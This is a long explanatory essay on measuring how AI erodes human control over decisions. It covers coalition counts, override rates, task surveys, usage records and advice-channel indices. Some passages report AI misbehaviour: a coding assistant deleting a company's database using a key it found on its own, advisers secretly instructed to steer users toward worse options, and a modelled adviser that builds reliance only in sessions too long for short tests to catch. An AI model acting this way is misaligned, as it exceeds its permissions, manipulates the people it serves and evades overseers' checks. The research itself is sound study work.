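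*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, by another co-author, gives two reasons why loyal AI might not be enough. First, companies and governments pursue goals such as profit or national security, and use people only while people are the best means to those goals, so AI loyal to a company would serve its profits. Second, competition could force people to rely on AI they do not trust, because refusing would mean losing to those who accept. Someone studying loyalty would have to ask whom each system serves when its user and its owner disagree, since the insurance company's AI could be perfectly loyal to the company and still refuse valid claims.

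*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and people will have better AI to help by then. This is a reasonable case for putting off expensive remedies, but it holds only if someone notices the problem while people can still respond. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could also weaken people's ability to respond.

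Waiting is an especially bad idea for measurement, because nobody can collect the starting values later. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the argument relies on an assumption about how well institutions serve people today, which could be wrong. If an insurer never recorded how often claimants won their appeals when people decided every claim, a success rate of 12 percent under AI could be a decline or an improvement.

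## Counting whose agreement a decision needs

Labour's share of income and the other indicators above give little idea of who could have stopped a particular decision. Moon and Boudreaux propose a more direct measure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They identify the groups with enough power to settle a decision and count how many members of those groups are people and how many are AI systems. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

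### Decisive coalitions

A coalition is any group of participants in a decision. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive for a choice if its members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four members are also decisive, but not minimal, because they would still win if one left.

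Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking which coalitions are decisive, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. This requires a list of the participants, the options, and the rule that turns the participants' wishes into a result. Such a list is easy to draw up for a court or company board but much harder for a market.

The rule also has to be the one that operates in practice. In April 2026, an AI coding assistant deleted the customer database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in nine seconds. According to The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), it used an access key that it had found in an unrelated file, and no person had to approve the deletion. For that choice the assistant was a decisive coalition of one, whatever the company's rules said about who was in charge. (PocketOS eventually got its data back.)

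### A panel of five

Suppose the invented insurance company has a panel of five people who hear appeals against refused claims and decide by majority. The company then replaces them with AI systems, one at a time. The panel always has ten minimal decisive coalitions of three members each, but their make-up changes:

| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only | What people can do if they all agree |
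|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Decide alone |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Decide alone |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | Decide alone |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | Neither decide nor block |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | Neither decide nor block |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Nothing, as no people remain |

With five votes and majority rule, people never reach a stage where they can only block. If they have too few votes to win, the AI members have at least three and can win without them. A blocking stage appears only if the panel needs more than a bare majority:

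| AI members | Three votes needed | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decide alone | Decide alone | Decide alone |
| 1 | Decide alone | Decide alone | Only block |
| 2 | Decide alone | Only block | Only block |
| 3 | Neither | Only block | Only block |
| 4 | Neither | Neither | Only block |
| 5 | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The value of being able to block a decision depends on what happens when neither side has enough votes to decide. If the original refusal stands in a deadlock, two people who block the AI members from rejecting an appeal have achieved nothing for the claimant.

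Under majority rule, people lose the ability to decide appeals alone only when a third AI member joins, but they can lose most of their influence before then because they don't always agree. Suppose each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, and the AI members run on the same model and always vote alike. With one AI member, the four people split evenly on 37.5 percent of appeals, and the AI settles those. With two, the three people disagree on 75 percent of appeals, and the AI pair settles all of those. The number of possible three-person majorities gives some warning of this loss, because it falls from ten with no AI members to four with one and one with two.

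The counts don't show whether the AI members are independent, which also makes a big difference. Suppose two people who agree face three AI members. If the AI members vote independently and at random, the people need only one of them on their side and win seven times out of eight. If the three are copies that always vote alike, the people win half the time. The coalition counts are the same in both cases, so anyone using them should treat copies of one model as a single member with several votes.

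### Three routes and an end state

Replacing panel members with AI systems involves two of the three ways Moon and Boudreaux identify in which AI can reduce human agency. One is "human disenfranchisement", meaning fewer people in decision-making roles, and the other is "AI enfranchisement", meaning AI systems gain the power to decide. The two can also happen separately. If the company cut its panel to three people because an AI system now handled the easy appeals, the panel would have no AI members, but any two people could settle a case that used to take three.

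The other route is "AI agenda control", in which an AI system has no vote but shapes the options that people see. Boudreaux told RAND that this would be "practically invisible", because people would not know about the options it had excluded. Suppose an AI system screens appeals and passes one in ten to a panel of five people. Nobody on the panel can help a claimant whose appeal was screened out, but counting only voters would leave out the system's influence, because everyone who votes is human. Counting the system as a participant would fix this. A successful appeal then needs the system and three of the panelists, so each minimal coalition for granting an appeal has four members, one of them an AI.

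The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This resembles Arrow's impossibility theorem in social choice theory. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, explains that when there are at least three options, any rule for combining people's rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions gives one voter complete control, so no voting rule is perfect. Because the theorem is about voting rules, it gives no reason to expect real institutions to drift towards this end state.

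Taken literally, the end state is also a poor guide to whether people are in charge. A panel of five people who must be unanimous already meets the description, because its only minimal coalition is all five of them. A panel of five independent AI systems that decide by majority has ten minimal coalitions, so it does not meet the description, even though people have no say in it. Judging whether people are in charge therefore requires knowing who belongs to the minimal coalitions as well as how many there are.

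Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to recover from the end state. AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Only the first reason follows from counting coalitions, because a group that can settle every choice can also decide whether to share its power. The other two need separate evidence.

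### Minimum human presence

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets voluntary standards for AI in the United States, could treat the make-up of these coalitions as one dimension of AI risk.

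The wording of such a rule would matter a lot. Requiring "at least two people on every panel" would allow a panel of two people and three AI systems, on which the people could neither decide nor block anything on their own. Requiring "at least one person in every decisive coalition" would limit the AI systems to two of the five seats under majority rule, because three could win by themselves. Even that rule would guarantee people only a veto, and a person who approved everything would satisfy it.

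Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track coalitions over time. They want researchers to test how new AI models affect human decision-making, much as developers already test whether models could help with cyberattacks. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to do this. Auditing the model alone would not be enough, because the same model could advise a panel in one company and replace it in another.

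Researchers would need records of real decisions to fill in the coalition counts. Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. It would also help to know which options the AI removed and who could still have stopped the result. Override rates are the easiest to collect, but they are hard to interpret.

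### Clerks and scores in Poland

In May 2014, Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined which programmes a person could get from the local labour office, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. A computer assigned the profile, and a clerk could change it. This arrangement is now familiar, though the system was much simpler than today's AI.

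Clerks interviewed each person at a computer, and the system gave every piece of information a score from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. The questions sounded open-ended, but the answers were fixed in advance. The one about a person's main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. The system put 2 percent of unemployed people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

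Formally, a clerk who could change the profile was a decisive coalition of one. But the system had already limited what the clerk could record, and the profile then limited what help the clerk could offer. The unemployed person was in no coalition. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of the programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation that studied statistics from 100 labour offices, called for such a right. Without one, a person with the wrong profile depended on the clerk to notice and correct the mistake.

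### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose clerks in a system of this kind changed 100 profiles out of every 10,000, an override rate of 1 percent. (The figures are invented.) Even if every change corrected a real mistake, the rate would fit very different situations:

| Wrong profiles per 10,000 | Mistakes that clerks correct | Mistakes left in place |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 500 | 20% | 400 |
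| 2,000 | 5% | 1,900 |

In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that people correct, and *f* the share of right recommendations that people overturn by mistake, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

One observed number isn't enough to determine three unknown ones. Estimating *e* requires a way to check the system's accuracy, which outsiders often lack. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), a study of the Polish system's statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out that restricted access often makes it impossible to know whether such models use reliable data or apply the statistics correctly.

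Planting deliberate errors, as in the insurance company example, would give an estimate of *c*. Another test is to ask clerks, in a random sample of cases, to make their choice before they see the computer's. If their choice matches the computer's 70 percent of the time, but they accept 99 percent of profiles when they see the computer's choice first, then seeing the profile changes their decision in roughly 29 cases out of 100. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

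Comparing offices would also help. If all offices use the same scoring system and have similar clients, the system should be about equally accurate everywhere. If one office then overrides 5 percent of profiles and another overrides 0.1 percent, the difference is probably in how free clerks feel to disagree or how carefully they check.

Many decisions have no correct answer, so nobody can plant an error in them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions by asking 50 experienced analysts to examine some data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods or interpretations. Instead of planting an error, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about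 the coin flip.

They chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time. The agent's preferences were random, so the figure would have been about 50 percent if the agent had made no difference. Someone who did not know the preferences were random might take the 14 percent override rate as a sign of healthy independence.

The coin flips for the four earlier choices also correctly predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. A separate coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured. Its effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. This looks a lot like agenda control, because the agent had much of its influence before the analysts reached the decision a supervisor would be most likely to check.

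The trial was small, and the analysts had little to lose by following the agent because both options were reasonable. It therefore measured the agent's influence, but not whether they would have accepted bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this with 233 people. Some of their AI advisers had a secret instruction to promote a worse option, such as a product with a hard-to-cancel subscription. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight times.

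Asking people whether they are in control would probably not reveal the problem. At least three-quarters of the people with a misleading adviser still called it helpful. In the trial with analysts, more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

Expertise seems to help people resist accepting AI output unchecked. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to check the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The sample is small, so this is tentative, but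 it suggests that employers who reward speed will discourage the checking that makes human review useful.

### The final decision in a Maven strike

The US military uses Maven, an AI system supplied by Palantir, to help select targets. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a human made the final decision, but this is not an official finding.

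If a person had to approve the strike, every decisive coalition for it included a person, which would have met the minimum requirement that Moon and Boudreaux propose. That does very little to explain how the school became a target. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military had not updated its intelligence record. An officer who saw only the old record could have refused the strike but would have had no obvious reason to.

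EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. People may have put the site on a list years earlier and the software merely passed it along, in which case the main failure was in human record-keeping. Or Maven may have moved the site up the list, and analysts may have skipped checks they would otherwise have made. Either way, a human would have made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the public could not tell which explanation was closer to the truth.

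If the Pentagon released the number of proposed targets that officers rejected, an override rate for the whole campaign would be some help, but knowing how much time the officers had would help more. To use invented figures, if officers had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, 20 officers sharing the work around the clock would have almost half an hour per target, while two would have less than three minutes. For the Minab strike itself, investigators would need to establish who or what proposed the site, what the approving officer saw, and whether anyone had warned that it was a school. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires taking the strike seriously to prevent the next failure, which would be hard without this information.

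Since the strike, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If an AI check can stop a strike, officers need the AI's agreement to order one, and a coalition count would record a loss of human power. Coalition counts measure who has control, but less human control can sometimes be safer. An AI check that detected the school, for example, might have saved the people in it.

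### Could people take over again?

Poland stopped using its profiling system in 2019, after what GISWatch calls a successful human rights intervention. The system played no part in that decision, and clerks had kept interviewing unemployed people throughout. It helps to count coalitions separately for individual cases and for the decision to keep or remove the system, because people may have almost no influence over the cases while fully controlling whether the system stays.

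Taking control back also requires people who can do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people's skills change as they delegate more to AI. They assume that learning requires practice and some existing ability, and that people forget what they do not use. Past a critical threshold, people lose skill and become lastingly dependent on AI. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a related model in which AI gives individuals less reason to learn, so the community's shared knowledge declines. In this model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good.

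People may rarely overrule a system because it is nearly always right. If these models are correct, that reliability can also cause people to lose the ability to notice when the system goes wrong, so a low override rate can be a concern even when the system is accurate. Both models depend on assumptions about how people learn and forget, so a particular organisation can't use their thresholds to predict when its own staff will lose that ability.

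An organisation could test whether its staff can still do the work without the system by switching it off for a random sample of cases and recording how long people take and how many mistakes they make. In an invented example, a labour office normally handles 1,000 cases a week. In the system's first year, clerks working without it manage 900. By the third year they manage 600, and by the fifth only 300, while the override rate stays at 1 percent throughout. The test would show a serious decline that did not appear in the override rate. The office should report results for new clerks separately, because longer-serving clerks may still be relying on skills they learned before the system arrived.

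These drills test whether people could do the work, but managers arrange them in advance and everyone agrees to take part. In a real dispute, the clerks might want the system off while the ministry or the supplier wanted it on. To assess such a dispute, the office would also need to know who has the legal right to switch the system off, who holds the passwords, and whether the supplier's contract allows a shutdown.

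## Who directs the work: task surveys and records of AI use

Drills and planted errors can show who controls the decisions in one office, but only if its managers agree to the test. Researchers can study far more people by asking workers how involved they want to be in their tasks, or by analysing the conversations that AI companies store, but both methods give less direct evidence about control.

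### How much involvement workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced the Human Agency Scale, which rates how much a task needs a person once AI is available:

| Level | Who does the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI system, entirely on its own |
| H2 | The AI system, with a little human input for the best results |
| H3 | Both as equal partners, who do better together than either would alone |
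| H4 | The AI system, which needs human input to finish the task |
| H5 | The AI system, which cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Between January and May 2025, researchers surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Workers rated only tasks they said they knew. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement the tasks needed with the AI systems of the time.

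The two groups chose the same level for 227 tasks (26.9 percent). Workers chose a higher level, meaning more need for people, for 401 tasks (47.5 percent), and the experts did so for the other 216. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

Many of the mismatches are probably noise. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so two groups with identical views would still have differed on many tasks. But if the mismatches were only noise, each group should have chosen the higher level about equally often. Workers chose it almost twice as often as the experts did, which is better evidence of a real difference than the low rate of agreement.

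Part of the disagreement between workers and experts may be about what AI can do, not about who should be in charge. Shao and colleagues describe the answers as the level workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who wants to hand over the invoices but doubts that AI can read them would choose a high level of collaboration. When workers talked about using AI in their jobs, 28 percent expressed fears or other negative feelings, and 45 percent of that group did not trust AI to be accurate or reliable. A separate question asked how much they wanted AI to do each task completely, and for 46.1 percent of tasks the average answer was above the midpoint.

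The experts' ratings are also out of date, because AI agents can now work for hours on their own. Experts rating the same tasks today would probably choose lower levels for many of them, and the gap would widen unless workers had changed their minds too.

The Human Agency Scale measures how much people are involved in a task, not how much authority they have over it. The hypothetical Aviation Maintenance Automator cannot function without a technician's eyes and hands, so it meets the definition of H5, yet the technician only follows instructions. A manager who sets a budget and a list of approved suppliers, then lets an AI system do the buying, would be near H1 while still making the important decisions.

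### What the user wants and what the AI does

Records of use have the advantage of showing what people do rather than what they say they would like. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model labelled each conversation twice using O\*NET's list of 332 general work activities, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did.

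If a user asks for help with a faulty computer, for example, the user's goal is to solve a computer problem and the AI's action is to advise on technology. If a user asks the AI to correct the spelling in a research paper, both labels are editing. In 40 percent of conversations, the labels for the user's goal and the AI's action had nothing in common. A record labeled only "computer support" would not show whether the AI had done a support worker's job or had advised a person who repaired their own machine.

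Tomlinson and colleagues use the difference to predict whether AI will take over tasks or assist workers in each occupation. People in media and finance seem relatively likely to hand tasks over, while in food service AI is more likely to assist. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against treating this as a forecast of which jobs will disappear. Cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose.

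Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, applied the method to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with M365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The average conversation had 1.68 user goals and 3.26 AI actions. In 2024 the figures were about three and six, so the AI still did roughly two things for each thing the user wanted. (The lower totals don't show that conversations became simpler, because the newer study considered only the 20 likeliest activities on each side.)

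Counts and colleagues describe this use as generally assistive, which may be right, but the ratio can't establish it. Suppose a manager asks whether to close a branch, and the AI system forecasts its sales, compares it with other branches and recommends closure. She has one goal and the AI takes three actions. Whether she makes the decision depends on what she does with the recommendation after the conversation ends.

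### Handing a task over or working on it together

Anthropic's Economic Index, the source of the Claude figures in the payroll studies, sorts conversations into five types by how people work with the model. Anthropic counts two of them as automation. In "directive" conversations, the user gives Claude a task and it completes the task with little discussion. In a "feedback loop", the user adds short corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. Anthropic counts the other three as augmentation. In these, the user works through a task with Claude in several rounds, asks for comments on their own work, or asks for an explanation.

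Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for its Claude.ai website. The August figures for augmentation and automation were calculated from the changes it reports between August and November.

| | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, according to Anthropic's next report (Anthropic (2026)). Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is still towards automation because the automated share was higher in November than at the start of the year, but three readings that go up and then down are weak evidence of a trend.

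The website also contains a shrinking share of the work, because coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic (2025) found automation in 77 percent of business API use, compared with about half of conversations on the website. If people take their most automated work elsewhere, the remaining conversations will look more collaborative even if nobody has changed how they work.

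Automation in the API data fell sharply by February 2026, but this may reflect how the records divide the work more than people taking any of it back. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had by then become a large part of the API traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests that receive separate labels.

The most useful recent figures come from comparing the same kind of work in different products. Anthropic (2026) used data from spring 2026 to rate how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when they wanted the same kind of output. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced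 one had a single human prompt.

People who write blog posts with a coding agent may be unusually happy to delegate. Still, a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Anthropic's Sonnet models, so a better model doesn't explain the whole gap. How much control people keep seems to depend partly on which interface they use.

Anthropic also linked the records of about 9,700 users to a survey. Those who delegated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and autonomy at work over the next year, and they reported learning as much as other users. This is only weak evidence that delegation is harmless, because the sample leaves out infrequent users and about 30 percent of the people in it work in computing. People are also poor judges of an AI system's influence on them, as the experiment with misleading advisers showed.

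Microsoft and Anthropic each study their own users. Outsiders can't read the conversations, for good privacy reasons, so they can't check the labels. Both companies also have a commercial interest in presenting their products as assistants. Comparing the companies' figures doesn't solve these problems, because they have different customers and use different categories.

Even with perfect labels, "augmentation" would not necessarily mean that a person had kept control. A person who asks Claude to translate a contract and uses the result has automated a task but probably hasn't lost control over anything important. Someone who spends 60 messages asking what to say to a partner, and sends each suggested reply unchanged, could well be counted under augmentation, because the label covers working through a task together.

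### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge*, a study mainly by Anthropic researchers, looks for conversations of that second kind. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

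- An AI assistant could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Her beliefs would then be distorted.
- She could know the facts, but absorb the assistant's view that economic needs should come before nature, although she doesn't believe this on reflection.
- She could know the facts and her own mind, but ask the assistant to write her comment to the planners and send one that misstates her position.

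The researchers examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model first removed conversations where distortion was unlikely to be an issue, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the ratings measure a conversation's potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. For example, confirming a user's theory about a government plot is rated as severe potential for distorting beliefs, while failing to correct a wrong statistic is rated as mild.

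Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates vary a lot by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent in software development. Low rates can still involve many people. At 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 would be about 76,000.

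The severe rates are also the least certain. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate could distort their count. If the model wrongly marked one conversation in 3,000 as severe for beliefs, those errors would account for about 500 of the roughly 1,150 it found. The researchers say their figures are not precise estimates.

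The researchers found fewer conversations in which the user appeared to have come to a false belief (about 1 in 2,100) or acted against their own values (about 1 in 5,600). Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the chatbot.

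### More of it, or more visible?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

The rise came soon after Anthropic released two new models, but it was spread over several months, which a release alone wouldn't explain. A shift toward more personal subjects doesn't fully explain it either, since the share of conversations with disempowering potential also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of rated conversations may have changed. For example, suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are complaints about simple failures and 20 have disempowering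 potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the same 20 conversations make up 2.9 percent of the total instead of 2 percent. The researchers can't say which explanation is right.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief continued to give good ratings.

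This matters because developers use human preferences to train models. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering replies appeared. Its scores favored such replies less than users' ratings would suggest, but did not discourage them.

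### Why delegation can be harmless

If the woman in the forest example had told the assistant exactly what she thought, read its draft and sent it, she would have delegated the writing, but the comment would still express her view. *Who's in Charge* therefore doesn't count delegation as disempowerment in itself. It treats deference the same way. Children defer to parents and patients to doctors, and this becomes a problem only if it leaves them with false beliefs or leads them to act against their values.

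The study applies the same test to lost skills. Most people who use satellite navigation could not find their way by the stars, and are no worse off for it. That is reasonable for one driver, but less so for an organisation, such as the labour office, that may one day have to work without its software.

The definition also leaves out how much a person can change their situation. The researchers accept that prisoners can be empowered by this definition if they understand their situation and act on their own values within it. None of the three kinds of distortion applies to a claimant at the invented insurance company who understands exactly why the system refused her claim, disagrees with the decision, and has nobody to appeal to.

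### With the adviser and without

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes an index based on results. It applies to an AI system that can only give advice, which sounds safe because people are free to ignore it. In simplified form,

disempowerment = *V*(alone) − *V*(with the adviser),

where *V*(alone) is the most the person could have achieved at the start without the adviser, and *V*(with the adviser) is what they can now expect to achieve. Both use the person's original aims.

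Suppose a retired teacher wants a steady income from her savings, and we score the results from 0 to 100 by that aim. These are invented scores after a year of following an AI adviser:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| The best she could have done alone at the start | 70 |
| The best she could do alone from now on | 62 |
| What she can be sure of, however bad the advice becomes | 45 |
| What she can expect with this adviser | 55 |

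Her disempowerment is 70 − 55, or 15. Oberman splits the index into parts. In this example, she has already lost 8 points because of earlier advice, perhaps through an investment she can't reverse. Another 17 are at risk because she now follows much of the advice without checking it. She gets 10 of those back because the adviser is not as bad as it could be, so the total is 8 + 17 − 10, or 15.

If the adviser were good enough to bring her expected score to 80, the index would be −10, a gain. This is another reason not to treat delegation alone as disempowerment. But her guaranteed score would still be only 45, so a company that changed the adviser's instructions could harm her as much as before. Anyone using the index should report the guaranteed score beside it.

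Because the index is based on her original aims, an adviser can't improve its result by changing what she wants. If it talked her into enjoying risky shares, she might rate her new portfolio at 90, but the index would still be 15. But people sometimes change their aims for good reasons. If she had learned that prices will rise and that a steady income won't be enough, the index would count acting on this as a loss. Oberman leaves the question of how to handle changing aims to future work.

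The paper's main results are about how reliance grows. If ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, then after each round

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, someone who starts out ignoring the advice follows it 60 percent of the time after ten rounds. If the adviser then stops building reliance, it takes about 34 more rounds for that share to halve.

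An adviser trained to win approval in each round has a reason to build reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough for the gains to outweigh the effort. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15, so a developer who tested only short sessions would find nothing wrong. The ratings in *Who's in Charge* have a similar weakness because they cover one conversation at a time. Checking each piece of advice for bad influence would also miss messages that build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

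These results describe a deliberately crude model in which, each round, a person either obeys the advice or does what they would have done without it. Real people also use advice to form their own plans. For example, a driver might guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. The index always compares people with what they could do at the start, although that ability may fade. To estimate the index for real people, researchers would have to record their aims at the start and give the adviser to a random half of them, since nobody can observe what one person would have achieved both with and without the adviser.

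### Decisions outside the conversation

All these records begin with a person typing. At the invented insurance company, the claims system might send 100,000 claims a year to a language model through an API and receive a decision on each. The claimants take no part in these exchanges. A classifier could label them all as automation, but the label would not show whether an auditor later overturned a decision or whether the claimant knew how to appeal. *Who's in Charge* leaves out such traffic because it covers only consumer conversations.

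Even when a person starts the work, they may see little of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half of their working week. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so some of what they know about the work now comes from a summary. Few companies use AI this heavily, but Anthropic may be an early example of what others will face. Agents may also interact more with one another, and Anthropic expects that simple classifiers could fail to interpret those exchanges.

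Conversation records also don't show how companies respond to AI, such as when a company decides not to advertise a job or a manager decides to let an agent approve refunds. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft study, is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. The interviews can't show how common these changes are, since all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers.

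People can also lose influence when each conversation is harmless on its own, which is closer to what the gradual disempowerment argument is about. Suppose 2,000 residents use AI to write to the council about the forest, and every letter says what its sender believes. The council then has an AI system condense the letters into one page, which omits the endangered species that 900 of them mentioned. Each resident's conversation would be rated "none". Finding the loss would require comparing the letters with the page the councillors read.

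## Software development, where titles stay and the work changes

Programming leaves better records of who did what than most office work. A programmer who wants to change a company's software submits the change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve or reject. Approved changes are merged into the main code. GitHub, which many companies use for this, records who submitted each change and who approved it. Researchers can therefore follow both jobs and decisions in the same occupation, and AI has already changed both.

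### Hiring after a coding assistant arrives

Studies of young workers in jobs exposed to AI compare occupations, so a slump in one industry can look like an effect of AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) compares firms instead. It follows 5,414 large firms, which employ 38 percent of American programmers, from January 2021 to June 2025. All were already using GitHub when it launched the enterprise version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in January 2023.

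Comparing adopters with non-adopters would have been misleading, because adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021. Depending on the measure, that comparison shows either a 10 percent fall in technical hiring or a 7 percent rise in technical headcount. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of firms' regular contract reviews with GitHub, which were set before Copilot went on sale. Large firms can buy a new tool more easily at a review, when their lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting, so an early review leads some firms to adopt Copilot sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

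A year after a review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole drop came from the firms that adopted because of the review. In log points, the drop at those firms was

0.079 ÷ 0.193 = 0.41,

or about 34 percent. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29 percent, which is the study's main figure. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent, so the 29 percent is a very rough estimate. The 7.6 percent is on firmer ground, though only just statistically significant.

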